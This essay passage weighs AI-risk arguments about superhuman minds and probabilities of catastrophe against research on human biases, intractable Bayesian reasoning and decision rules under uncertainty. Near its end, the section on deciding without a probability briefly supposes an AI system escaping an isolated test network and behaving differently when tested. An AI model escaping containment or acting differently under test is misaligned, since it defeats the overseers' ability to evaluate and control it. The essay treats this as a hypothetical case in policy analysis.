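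## Do human biases show that minds far better than ours are possible?

The comparison with evolution concerns what a trained machine might pursue. AI risk writers also claimed that machines could become far more capable than people. That claim requires a large gap, or headroom, between human cognitive performance and what is physically or computationally possible. If people already reasoned about as well as anything can, a machine with the wrong goals would be much less dangerous. Some of these writers cited experiments on human biases as evidence that the headroom is large.

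### What the argument rests on

In its simplest form, the argument from biases has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People's judgements depart systematically from the norms of logic and probability.
2. A mind that departs from these norms could reason much better than it does.
3. Engineers could build a mind without the flaws that evolution left in ours.
4. Therefore, minds that reason far better than people are possible.

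Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, came closest to arguing this way. He expected that an AI could improve itself far beyond the human level, and wrote that some of his confidence came from cognitive science, including research on heuristics and biases. This work suggested to him that humans are "very far short of optimal design". One of his examples was the Wason selection task, which people tend to get wrong although the brain has about 10¹⁴ processing elements. In a footnote he admitted that no single study should convince anyone and said he had formed his impression through long acquaintance with the field. Judging by his 2006 citations, he knew one side of the field much better than the other.

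However, he would have expected minds far better than ours to be possible "even without the embarrassing news from experimental psychology". He knew of no reason why minds should suddenly become much harder to improve just above the human level. Bostrom similarly described humans as "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted on organism.earth). The argument for this doesn't depend on experiments on biases. If intelligence increased gradually, the first species able to start a civilisation would have done so long before evolution reached any upper limit.

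Biases also play a small part in these writers' lists of the advantages machines could have. *Intelligence Explosion*, by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012), lists seven, and only the last, improved rationality, concerns biases. There they contrasted *Homo economicus*, who always does what best serves his goals, with Homer Simpson. Both are among Gigerenzer's three pictures of human nature, but the contrast doesn't include the third, which is his own view.

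Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) groups the advantages under hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and human handicaps, and includes biases among the handicaps. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists ten advantages, none of which is freedom from bias. AI Impacts reproduces the list in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. One of the ten is speed, since a neuron can fire about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor of the time ran at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Others include larger memory and the ability to make copies. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also relies on speed and copying, as well as on physical limits.

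Most of the case for headroom would therefore hold without the psychology. But speed and extra hardware don't automatically make a mind much better. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, which says that if n processors can share a fraction f of a task, they finish it 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast as one processor. If they can share nine-tenths of it, a thousand processors are slightly less than ten times as fast as one. Yudkowsky also believed that faster thinking alone would not make people superintelligent. To show that machines could think better as well as faster, he needed evidence that the brain's methods are poor, and the bias experiments seemed to provide it.

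### Why nobody can be a perfect Bayesian

Someone who accepts ecological rationality can object to the second premise. An error measured against an ideal norm shows how far a person is from the ideal, but the ideal may be out of reach. Suppose a driver who always heads for the nearest town travels 20 percent further than the shortest possible route. If nobody can calculate the shortest route, we can't infer from the 20 percent how much better any driver could do. A commenter on *Fundamentally Flawed, or Fast and Frugal?* called the missing standard "algorithm X", meaning the best way to decide with the resources and options people have.

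Exact Bayesian reasoning is out of reach in this way. Suppose a doctor wants to know how a set of yes-or-no facts about a patient are related. A full description gives a probability to every combination of answers, and n facts have 2ⁿ combinations. Ten facts have 1,024 combinations, thirty have over a billion, and three hundred have more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Most facts depend directly on only a few others, so a reasoner can usually store far fewer numbers than this. But in 1990 the computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved that working out the probabilities remains hard in general. His proof turns a logic puzzle into a question about probability. It starts with a formula such as "(A or B) and (not A or C)", only much longer, in which a fair coin decides whether each letter is true. It then adds a variable that is true exactly when the coin tosses satisfy the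 formula. The probability that this variable is true is the number of combinations that satisfy the formula, divided by 2ⁿ, where n is the number of letters.

Anyone who can tell whether that probability is above zero can also tell whether the formula has a solution. For the hardest formulas, every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the number of letters, and most computer scientists doubt that a fundamentally faster method exists. Three years later, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even approximating such probabilities to a guaranteed accuracy is hard in general.

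This applies to computers as well as brains, so no AI will be a perfect Bayesian either. AI risk writers who measure people against Bayes's rule are using a standard that no machine could fully meet.

However, intractability doesn't excuse every error. The mammography problem has one disease and one test, so there are only four combinations, and the Linda problem needs no calculation at all. A defender of this excuse has to add that people use the same shortcuts on small problems that they need for large ones. That is a plausible claim about how the mind works, but it needs its own evidence.

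### Counting the cost of thinking

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-Rational Analysis*, proposed a standard that a real mind could meet. Resource rationality is the best use of limited computation, with the cost of thinking counted. Its roots include work in computer science on reasoning under scarce resources, such as the 1989 paper by Horvitz and colleagues that Yudkowsky cited in his chapter on biases. In simplified form, the best procedure h* is

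h* = argmax over h in H of ( E[u(outcome) | h] − E[cost of computation | h] )

H is the set of procedures the brain can carry out, and u is how good the outcome is for the person. The first term is the expected utility of using a procedure, and the second is the time and effort the procedure is expected to take.

Anchoring can be a sensible compromise between accuracy and time, even though it looks like a defect. In 2018 Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues modelled people as starting from the anchor and adjusting their estimate in small steps. Each step takes the same amount of time and, on average, brings the estimate closer to the right answer, but later steps help less than earlier ones.

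Suppose a person's starting number is 80 too low and each step of thought halves the remaining error. She loses 1 point for each unit of error and 4 points for each step.

| Steps | Remaining error | Cost of thinking | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 1 | 40 | 4 | 44 |
| 2 | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 21 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 20 | 22.5 |

She should stop after four steps, when her estimate is still 5 too low. A psychologist would call its lean towards the anchor a bias, but she can't do better with these costs, so her headroom is zero.

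Lieder and his colleagues tested the model by varying the penalties for time and for errors separately. People adjusted further when the penalty for errors was higher and less far when the penalty for time was higher, whether they had come up with the starting number themselves or been given it. This supports the model, though people can respond to penalties in the right direction without choosing the best number of adjustment steps. The result also fits poorly with the experiments Yudkowsky reported, in which paying people for accuracy hardly reduced anchoring.

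The framework can make almost any error look optimal if a researcher may choose the cost of thinking after seeing the results. This weakness resembles Gigerenzer's complaint about representativeness. The 2018 experiments avoided much of the problem because the researchers set the costs themselves.

### What better hardware would change

Even if people used their brains perfectly, a different mind might do better. Suppose each step of thought in the example took away 0.4 points instead of 4. It would then be best to stop after seven steps, with an error of about 0.6. The person who stopped after four steps made no mistake, but a mind that lost fewer points per step would get closer to the truth. In Lieder and Griffiths's terms, a computer has different computational costs and a different set of possible procedures, so its best procedure may be much better than ours.

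Sotala gave a version of this reply in a 2012 article. He cited Gigerenzer and Brighton for the view that some biases come from methods that are the best possible given human computing resources. He answered that a digital mind could use more computing power or rewrite its methods to suit its surroundings.

That answers the view he described, but Gigerenzer and Brighton had made a stronger claim. They thought simple rules could beat complicated methods even with unlimited computation, because complicated methods have high variance when data are scarce. A faster computer would still have this problem if it had only the same twenty cases to learn from. It would need more cases, which copies of a digital mind might gather and share, or better assumptions about what to expect. Parpart and colleagues' results suggest that better assumptions would help, since an intermediate prior beat the simple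 rules in every data set.

Sotala also wrote that people with higher general intelligence are less prone to overconfidence and hindsight bias, so limited computing power probably causes some errors. He cited a 1998 article by Stanovich and West, but in a 2000 article they found almost no relation between overconfidence and ability.

For some problems, faster hardware helps little. If each extra fact doubles the time a calculation takes, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more facts in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Yudkowsky considered a similar scenario for AI, which he called an "intelligence fizzle". Each small gain in ability would require many times more computing power, so an AI that tried to improve itself would soon stall.

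He thought human evolution was evidence against this. Our brains are only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so a large gain in ability did not require an exponential increase in hardware. He accepted that much of the human advantage could come from language and large populations, which let people accumulate knowledge, but he doubted that these explained nearly all of the advantage.

Better algorithms can also greatly speed up work on problems that are hard in general. Sotala cites a report by the American president's science advisers on a standard production-planning problem, which computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Between 1991 and 2008, better algorithms alone made software for mixed integer programming, where some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, about 30,000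 times faster. Mixed integer programming is intractable in the worst case, so a proof of worst-case difficulty is weak evidence of how much programmers can still improve performance on typical problems.

### Why evolution may have left room for improvement

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, the paper on human enhancement that came up in the 2009 LessWrong discussion, Bostrom and Sandberg argue that anyone who proposes to improve a human trait should first explain why evolution has not already improved it. They call this an evolutionary heuristic and allow three kinds of answer.

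The first is changed trade-offs, meaning that evolution shaped the trait under conditions that no longer hold. The brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, and larger heads make childbirth harder. Both constraints limited the evolution of larger brains, but neither applies to a computer in a building with its own power supply.

The second is value discordance, where a trait helped our ancestors reproduce but doesn't serve what we want now. Sotala describes a theory that people evolved to overestimate their chances of success because confidence attracts allies. If this is right, overconfidence may have served its original purpose very well, but an engineer who wanted only accurate forecasts could still design a mind without it.

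The third is evolutionary restrictions, where natural selection can't easily produce a good design. Yudkowsky's example is the freely rotating wheel, which is highly efficient but has evolved only a handful of times. Selection is also slow and wasteful. By a standard formula he gives, a new mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. A mutation with a 1 percent advantage therefore has about a 98 percent chance of disappearing. If it does spread, the process takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N, or roughly 1,840 generations in a population of 10,000.

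These are good reasons to expect some headroom, and a supporter of ecological rationality can accept all three. But Bostrom and Sandberg ask for a specific explanation for each trait, which a list of biases doesn't provide. To use the conjunction fallacy as evidence of headroom, someone would have to say which trade-off has changed or which better design evolution could not reach.

In *Demons of Ecological Rationality* (2018), Maria Otworowska, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues questioned how well heuristics could fit their environments. They treated adaptation as a search for a set of heuristics that works well enough in a given environment, and proved that this search is itself intractable in general. Gigerenzer offers simple heuristics as a way to avoid impossible calculations, but a mind, or the evolution that produced it, still has to find the right ones.

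The result weakens any assumption that people already have nearly the best heuristics for their circumstances, so it supports the view that there is room for improvement. But it also suggests that improvement would be harder to achieve, because Sotala's digital mind would face the same kind of search when rewriting its heuristics to suit its environment. Like Cooper's theorem, this one concerns the general case, and real environments may have patterns that make the search easier.

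### A ceiling just above us?

Even if evolution left room to improve on human minds, the improvement might gain us little. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* imagines a theorem that any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable. This resembles a real result in computer science, that a very simple computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory. Yudkowsky replied that many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. With endless paper and patience, such a person could carry out by hand a program that simulated a brilliant mathematician, but she still wouldn't understand linear algebra. So minds that could all run any program in principle can still differ greatly in what they understand.

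Yudkowsky also compared human and machine chess. Garry Kasparov played competitively against the computer Deep Blue while examining only about two moves a second, an efficiency Yudkowsky found astonishing. But a later program, Deep Rybka 3, was far stronger than Kasparov while running at 2.8 billion operations a second. By Yudkowsky's crude estimate, the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, so the program played better with less than a millionth of the computing power.

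For chess, this comes close to the comparison that the ecological objection requires, because the program did better with fewer resources. Nobody knows how to count the brain's operations properly, but the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without changing the conclusion. But the program could only play chess, while Kasparov's brain also had to see, talk and navigate, and a general mind may have to be worse at each task than a specialized one.

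### What machines already do better than experts

Later programs were less specialised. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver and colleagues, 2018) describes AlphaZero, a program built by the company DeepMind. Given only the rules of a game, AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. In chess, shogi and Go, it then beat programs that were already stronger than the best human players.

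Board games have fixed rules and no hidden information, so they are much simpler than most problems people face. But winning measures success regardless of whether Kahneman or Gigerenzer is right about the norms of rationality.

Results like these are better evidence than bias experiments that human performance can be exceeded. When most people fail the Linda problem, we learn that they didn't follow a rule, but we still have to argue about whether the rule applies and whether any feasible mind would do better across all the problems people face. When a machine outperforms experts at a task, we know that better performance is possible, even if the experts used their brains perfectly. The machine may have used far more electricity and practised far more than any person could, so its success doesn't prove that human methods are wasteful. The AI risk argument doesn't depend on that, because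 it concerns what machines can do with whatever resources they have.

We can't predict how well a machine would do at one task from its lead over people at another, so it is misleading to think of the room for improvement over human minds as a single distance. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes a common assumption that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, on a single scale. Kasparov and Deep Rybka would be hard to rank this way because the program played better chess but could not have held a conversation about it.

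## Can an unprecedented risk be given a probability?

Minds far better than ours may be possible, but we would still need to know how likely they are to cause a disaster. Writers on AI risk often give a probability, such as a 10 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity this century. Nothing like this has ever happened, so nobody can calculate the probability from past cases. Gigerenzer has a more general reason to distrust such estimates, because he thinks probability theory is reliable only for a certain kind of problem.

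### Small worlds

Gigerenzer's distinction between risk and uncertainty goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who drew it in 1921. For Knight, a situation involves risk when people know the probabilities, either from the design of a device, such as a die, or from long experience, as with car accidents. Gigerenzer also requires that people be able to list everything that might happen, an idea he takes from Leonard Savage.

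Savage's theory of rational choice applies to what he called a small world, in which all possible states and consequences are listed and each action leads to one known consequence in each state. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can treat the problem this way. Two actions and two states, rain or dry, give four cases. She multiplies the value of each case by its probability, adds the results for each action, and chooses the action with the higher total. Savage considered planning a picnic too open a problem for this method, and for such problems he recommended the proverb "You can cross that bridge when you come to it".

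Gigerenzer concludes that Bayesian methods are optimal only in small worlds. They may still work well elsewhere, but the proofs that they are optimal don't apply there.

Yudkowsky's 2006 draft includes a good example of someone treating a large world as a small one. Long-Term Capital Management was a hedge fund whose founders included two winners of the Nobel Prize in economics. In 1998 markets moved in ways that were almost impossible according to its historical model, and the fund lost more than $500 million in one day. The founders called this a "ten-sigma event", meaning ten standard deviations from the average. If market movements followed the usual bell curve, nobody should expect to see such a day in the age of the universe, so it is much more likely that the model was wrong.

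### Equal shares and last week's flu

Gigerenzer's favourite example comes from investing. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for working out how to divide money among assets so as to balance return against risk. In a standard version, the investor chooses the shares w that maximise

w′μ − (γ/2) w′Σw

Here μ is the list of expected returns, Σ is a table showing how much each asset's return varies and how the returns move together, and γ is how much the investor dislikes risk. For 50 funds, she has to estimate 50 expected returns, 50 variances and 1,225 covariances. The 1/N rule, which divides the money equally, needs no estimates. According to Gigerenzer and Sturm, Markowitz used it for his own retirement savings.

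DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared the 1/N rule with 14 more complicated models on seven datasets. They fitted each model to ten years of returns, used it to choose a portfolio for the next month, then moved forward a month and repeated the process. None of the models was consistently better than 1/N, though 1/N was not consistently best either. Gigerenzer and Sturm report that it ranked first on one measure of risk-adjusted return, second on how little trading it needed, and fifth on the Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above a safe investment by its volatility. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the comparison and found that 1/N was still hard to beat.

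Gigerenzer and Sturm add that an investor with 50 funds would need 500 years of data before Markowitz's method beat equal shares. But Collins warns in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* that the research behind this claim complicates it. The 500 years come from a simulation based on the American stock market, which assumes that returns follow the same probabilities for centuries. That is a small world whose probabilities the investor has to estimate. Equal shares do better there because her estimates vary too much from sample to sample, not because of an event nobody had thought of. A Bayesian who disliked risk and knew nothing to distinguish one fund from another would also divide her money equally.

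Forecasting flu comes closer to real uncertainty. Google Flu Trends used internet searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu. Its engineers chose 45 variables from 50 million search queries and trained the model on data from 2003 to 2007. The model missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak, which came outside the usual winter season. The engineers expanded the model to about 160 variables, and it then overestimated the number of visits for flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Google shut it down in 2015.

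In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) compared Google's model with a rule that uses a single number. The rule predicts that this week's share of visits will equal last week's, as reported by the CDC, the American public health agency. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was wrong by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google's model by 0.38. The CDC later revised its weekly reports, so the researchers also ran the test with the first version of each report, where available. The average error was then 0.27 for the rule, 0.42 for Google's model and 0.24 for a simple regression on the previous week's figure.

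Simplicity alone doesn't explain this. The researchers tried another rule that also uses a single number, the figure from the same week a year earlier, and its average error was 0.73. Castle, in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, argues that they confuse simplicity with adaptability. She seems to be right, because last week's figure already reflects a new outbreak and last year's doesn't.

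The successful rule for flu also depends on a new report every week, and relying on recent experience in the same way is dangerous for rare disasters. Someone who applied the rule to human extinction would predict survival every year and be wrong only in the year humanity died out. Yudkowsky describes a similar mistake among people on flood plains, who seem to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. When dams stop the small floods, people take fewer precautions, and the average yearly damage goes up.

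### Why Bayesians give a number anyway

A Bayesian can accept all these results and still say that people can't avoid probabilities, because their choices imply them. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion to prevent a disaster that would cost $100 billion. The expected saving exceeds the programme's cost if the probability of the disaster is above 1 percent. A minister who turns the programme down because nobody can know the probability still acts as if it were below 1 percent. In a comment on the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, a doctoral researcher made a related point about "p(doom)", a nickname for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. He wrote that the figure matters only in relation to particular decisions, so one should first work out the probabilities at which those decisions would change.

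Another argument is that people with inconsistent probabilities can be made to lose money. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 40 percent chance that an AI will pass some test by 2030 and a 70 percent chance that none will. She should be willing to pay $40 for a ticket worth $100 if one passes, and $70 for a ticket worth $100 if none does. If she buys both, she pays $110 and is certain to get back only $100. If her probabilities added up to less than 100 percent, someone could make money by buying both tickets from her. Sets of bets that guarantee a loss are called Dutch books, and she is safe from them only if her probabilities obey the usual laws of probability.

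Bayesians also argue that someone who refuses to give a number still makes a judgement but hides it. If an official calls a risk "negligible", nobody can tell whether she means one in a hundred or one in a million. When a researcher asked 23 NATO officers to put percentages on common expressions of likelihood, their answers varied widely. The blogger Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues for giving probabilities to events that can't be repeated, such as an election, a landing on Mars before 2050 or the destruction of humanity by AI.

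Giving a number doesn't always solve the communication problem, though. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. That baffled experts, since most people would not board an aircraft with a 15 percent chance of crashing.

### When nobody can list the outcomes

The betting argument doesn't show that a probability estimate is accurate. Someone who gives extinction a 1 percent chance and survival 99 percent is consistent, and so is someone who gives them 90 and 10 percent. Both are safe from Dutch books, but at least one of them has a very bad estimate. A person can also avoid sure losses without choosing a single probability. She might pay up to $20 for a ticket worth $100 if an event happens and up to $40 for one worth $100 if it doesn't. Nobody can profit by selling her both, and she has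 committed herself only to a range of 20 to 60 percent.

The argument from choices has a similar limit. The minister's refusal implies a probability below 1 percent only if the disaster would cost $100 billion and she chooses by expected value. If nobody knows what the disaster would cost, her refusal fits many combinations of probability and loss. If she chooses by some other rule, the 1 percent figure describes her behaviour and may not match any belief she holds.

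*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* makes the broader objection that none of the theorems Yudkowsky uses to support Bayesianism fully covers a problem as complex as the one Einstein faced. It adds that these theorems often allow for good reasoning that isn't Bayesian.

Yet Gigerenzer's objection doesn't make a probability of extinction meaningless. A forecaster can complete any list of outcomes by adding "something else". She can also ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, without listing all the ways it might happen.

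She has difficulty when she tries to justify or revise the number. Bayes's rule needs the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and nobody can say how probable any evidence is if "something else" is true. For example, before the Castle Bravo nuclear test, physicists expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. It reached 15 because of a reaction in lithium-7 that they had not considered, and at least one person died from the fallout. They would have been wise to set aside 5 percent for a reaction they had missed, but they could not have calculated that it should be 5 percent rather than 1 or 20.

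A Bayesian can always assign a probability to an unprecedented event and keep it consistent with her other probabilities, but this doesn't make it accurate. Gigerenzer has shown that her method is no longer guaranteed to be optimal outside small worlds, but he hasn't shown that a simple rule would do better for an event that has never happened. His evidence for simple rules comes from contests in which someone later finds out the right answer.

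### From "complete gibberish" to p(doom)

Yudkowsky once gave a 90 percent chance that people would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 as the most likely year. In the 2006 draft he wrote that this forecast now seemed to him "like complete gibberish", and asked where he had even got the numbers. He objected mainly to how narrow the forecast was, and wondered how he could ever have produced a "tight" distribution for such a problem. He did not reject probabilities altogether. The period is now over, but scoring the forecast would first require settling what he meant by Artificial Intelligence.

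In the same draft, Yudkowsky drew a distinction much like Knight's between an expert's strong confidence and a calculation based on accident statistics or on a precise, well-tested model. One can trust a calculation that a lottery ticket has one chance in 100 million of winning. But he thought that when an expert calls something a million to one without such a basis, the real odds are more like twenty to one, though he didn't offer this as an exact conversion.

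Later writers on AI risk have nevertheless relied heavily on probabilities. The Future Fund, a charitable foundation, ran an essay contest on them. Bates entered *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which gave a best estimate of 1.6 percent for a catastrophe caused by AI that people can't control. Bates's main argument was that averages mislead when the estimates behind them differ by several orders of magnitude. If there is a one in ten chance that the true risk is 30 percent, and otherwise it is 0.1 percent, the average is about 3 percent, although the true risk is probably far lower. This is a useful warning, but a government that doesn't know which case it is in and chooses by expected value still needs the average.

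### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, but doubt that anyone can justify the particular numbers for AI well enough to base laws on them. In their view, a government that restricts what people do, for instance by limiting the release of AI models, must give them reasons they can examine, a duty that private companies and individuals don't have.

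They consider three ways of supporting an estimate. An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, but AI extinction has no comparable group of past cases. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that a trend based on deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny risk, but it would describe today's systems rather than the future ones that worry people. For asteroids, scientists can use theory. They have seen thousands of small impacts and can work out from these how often large ones should occur. They can then use nuclear test data to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a model like this for AI.

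That leaves personal judgement, and judgements differ widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters said close to zero. Few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others.

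Forecasters' good records on other questions don't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1 percent whenever the true figure is lower. Their forecasts differ on only about 1 percent of events, and by very little even on those. Telling with confidence which forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under a common logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a tendency to overestimate rare risks.

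That conclusion is too strong, because one could look only at the forecasts of 1 percent. Suppose a forecaster gives 1 percent to 500 events whose true chance is one in a million each. If she were right, about five would happen, and the chance of none happening would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 percent. So 500 such forecasts would be enough to expose a large error. But nobody has 500 past forecasts about comparable threats to humanity, so this check isn't possible in practice.

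Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and those who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to someone who assigned zero probability to an event that happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher estimate. They say there could also be reasons for underestimates, but set these aside because they think the people who want restrictions should have to prove their case. That view concerns who must justify a law, so it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

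One would trust the superforecasters if forced to choose between the two groups, because in other fields training in forecasting has helped more than subject expertise. That evidence comes largely from geopolitics and may not carry over to a technology that changes quickly.

Forecasts of progress in AI are easier to check. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people together gave a 96 percent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. But on this question, that meant doing well in graduate examinations in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy. Forecasters need precise questions to build a track record, and the most important questions are hard to define that clearly.

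Defenders of forecasting reply that a probability can be useful before anyone knows whether it is right, because forecasters can revise it as evidence arrives. In December 2021 Metaculus users gave a 34 percent chance that Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022. They raised it to 45 percent by late January and to 70 percent on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. A government could have used those changes while commentators still disagreed. But one success proves little about forecasters' skill. Satellite images had also shown the Russian troops, whereas people who disagree about AI extinction often can't agree on what evidence should change their minds.

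A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves made a judgement about an unprecedented risk when they wrote that restricting AI development is likely to make extinction more probable. Another reader asked what the estimates measure. With an asteroid, one can estimate the danger if nobody does anything and then decide what to do. With AI, there is no clear "do nothing" case to estimate, because companies already try to make AI obey its users to satisfy customers. One person's 10 percent may therefore include future safety work that another's leaves out.

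### Separating evidence from ignorance

A forecaster can also report how much she doesn't know. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Between one and four of the six sides must therefore have stars. Lohn calls the lower proportion (1/6) Belief, the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the higher one (4/6) Plausibility, which is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

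For AI, an expert would divide 100 percent among evidence for catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I). Lohn calculates the probability of catastrophe as C/(C + N). An expert who thinks she has all the evidence she needs, with C = 25 percent and N = 75 percent, gets a probability of 25 percent. An expert who knows almost nothing, with C = 0.1 percent, N = 0.3 percent and I = 99.6 percent, gets the same result.

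The formula implicitly assumes that the missing evidence would divide in the same proportions as the known evidence. If the second expert instead divided her ignorance equally between the two outcomes, her probability would be almost 50 percent. Neither assumption is obviously right, so a single number can mean little when ignorance is large. As Lohn accepts, the method doesn't make the inputs more reliable, because experts would still be guessing at the strength of the evidence.

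### Deciding without a probability

Engineers often add a safety margin to protect people from things they can't predict. They might build a bridge to hold three times the heaviest load they expect. An AI company could similarly test how many steps of a cyberattack a system can carry out alone. If it thinks 20 steps would be dangerous, it could add strict controls at 10. This works only if the test measures the real danger and the next system doesn't jump from 9 steps to 30.

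Satisficing, Herbert Simon's term, means choosing the first option that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best. A regulator might accept the first plan that lets outside testers shut a system down, keeps the system inside its test network, and is affordable. If no plan meets all three requirements, the regulator has to lower a standard or refuse permission. A commenter on *probabilities prioritization and bayesian mindset* recommends a related method, robust decision making, which looks for a plan that does reasonably well in many different futures.

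The maximin rule chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. Suppose a government has to decide what to do about an AI system that finds security flaws in power station software. The government rates the harm in three situations on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Option | All goes well | Attackers build a similar system | The system misbehaves | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the system | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
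| Release it to everyone | 10 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Use it only on an isolated network | 5 | 20 | 40 | 40 |

The isolated network is the best choice under maximin. A ban does worse because it leaves the power stations unprotected against other people's systems. So choosing by the worst case alone doesn't always mean doing nothing.

However, the answer depends on what the government puts in the table. If a misbehaving system could escape from the network and cause harm of 90, the ban would be the maximin choice. Someone with enough imagination can also think of a way for any of the three options to end in human extinction. Even under the ban, the attackers' system might escape. All three would then score 100, and maximin would rank them equally. To get an answer, the government has to leave out possibilities it considers too far-fetched, which is a rough judgement of probability. The Bayesian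 complaint about hidden judgements is fair here, although deciding which dangers to take seriously requires much less precision than choosing between 1 percent and 3 percent.

The precautionary principle has a similar problem. Few people would dispute its weak form, in which lack of proof is no excuse for ignoring a serious danger. Its strongest form forbids anything nobody has proved safe. A government that applied the strong form consistently would have to forbid both the security system and the decision to do without it. Yudkowsky himself warned in 2006 against letting the mere suggestion of an existential risk shut down a project. He feared scientists would then stop mentioning such risks, which would be worse, and admitted he didn't know how to solve the problem.

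Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways asked them to add that the policies should also help if the risk is high. Requiring AI systems to be tested on an isolated network could meet both conditions. The tests would catch ordinary faults in a harmless system and give some warning about a dangerous one, provided it didn't behave differently when tested.

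## Is it better to remove biases or to build competences?

Psychologists have tried to teach people to judge evidence better through debiasing and boosting. Debiasing, which grew out of the heuristics-and-biases programme, trains people out of a known error, such as ignoring how rare a disease is. Boosting, which grew out of ecological rationality, gives them a skill or a format for judging well, such as counting cases in a group of 1,000. The AI risk writers who studied biases to think more clearly were relying on debiasing at a time when most attempts at it had had little success.

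### Debiasing, boosting and nudging

Suppose a doctor thinks that a positive mammogram almost certainly means cancer. In a debiasing course, she would learn that people neglect base rates, see that she has just done so, and be asked to watch for the mistake. This helps only if she later recognizes the same kind of problem and knows what to do about it. With a boost, she would learn to turn percentages into counts of women. She would still have to remember to do this, but she would not need to have heard of base-rate neglect.

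Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) define boosts as interventions that target people's competences instead of their immediate behaviour. They distinguish short-term boosts, which help only in one context, from long-term boosts, which add a skill that people can use whenever they like. Giving the doctor a leaflet that already contains the counts is a short-term boost, while teaching her to work out the counts herself is a long-term one.

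Boosting differs from nudging, which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made popular in 2008. A nudge presents a choice differently to change people's decisions in a predictable way, without banning any option or changing the financial incentives much. For example, an employer can enrol all its staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Many never get round to opting out, so more of them end up with a pension, but the employer has used their inertia without reducing it. A debiasing course would try to make staff procrastinate less, while a boost might teach them to plan their finances.

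Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest telling boosts from nudges by removing the intervention. If behaviour goes back to what it was, the intervention was a nudge, and if the effect lasts, it was a boost. They add that a boost needs people's cooperation, so its purpose has to be clear to them, while a nudge can work on someone who never notices it.

This test doesn't separate boosting from debiasing, because a good debiasing course should also have lasting effects. The two differ in what they teach, and in practice many lessons include some of each.

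### Games and videos

In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested training funded by an American intelligence research agency. They randomly assigned people in Pittsburgh to watch a 30-minute video or play a computer game for about an hour. The first experiment covered the habit of explaining people's behaviour by their character instead of their situation, the belief that one is less biased than others, and confirmation bias. The second covered anchoring, overreliance on representativeness, and social projection (assuming that others think and feel as one does).

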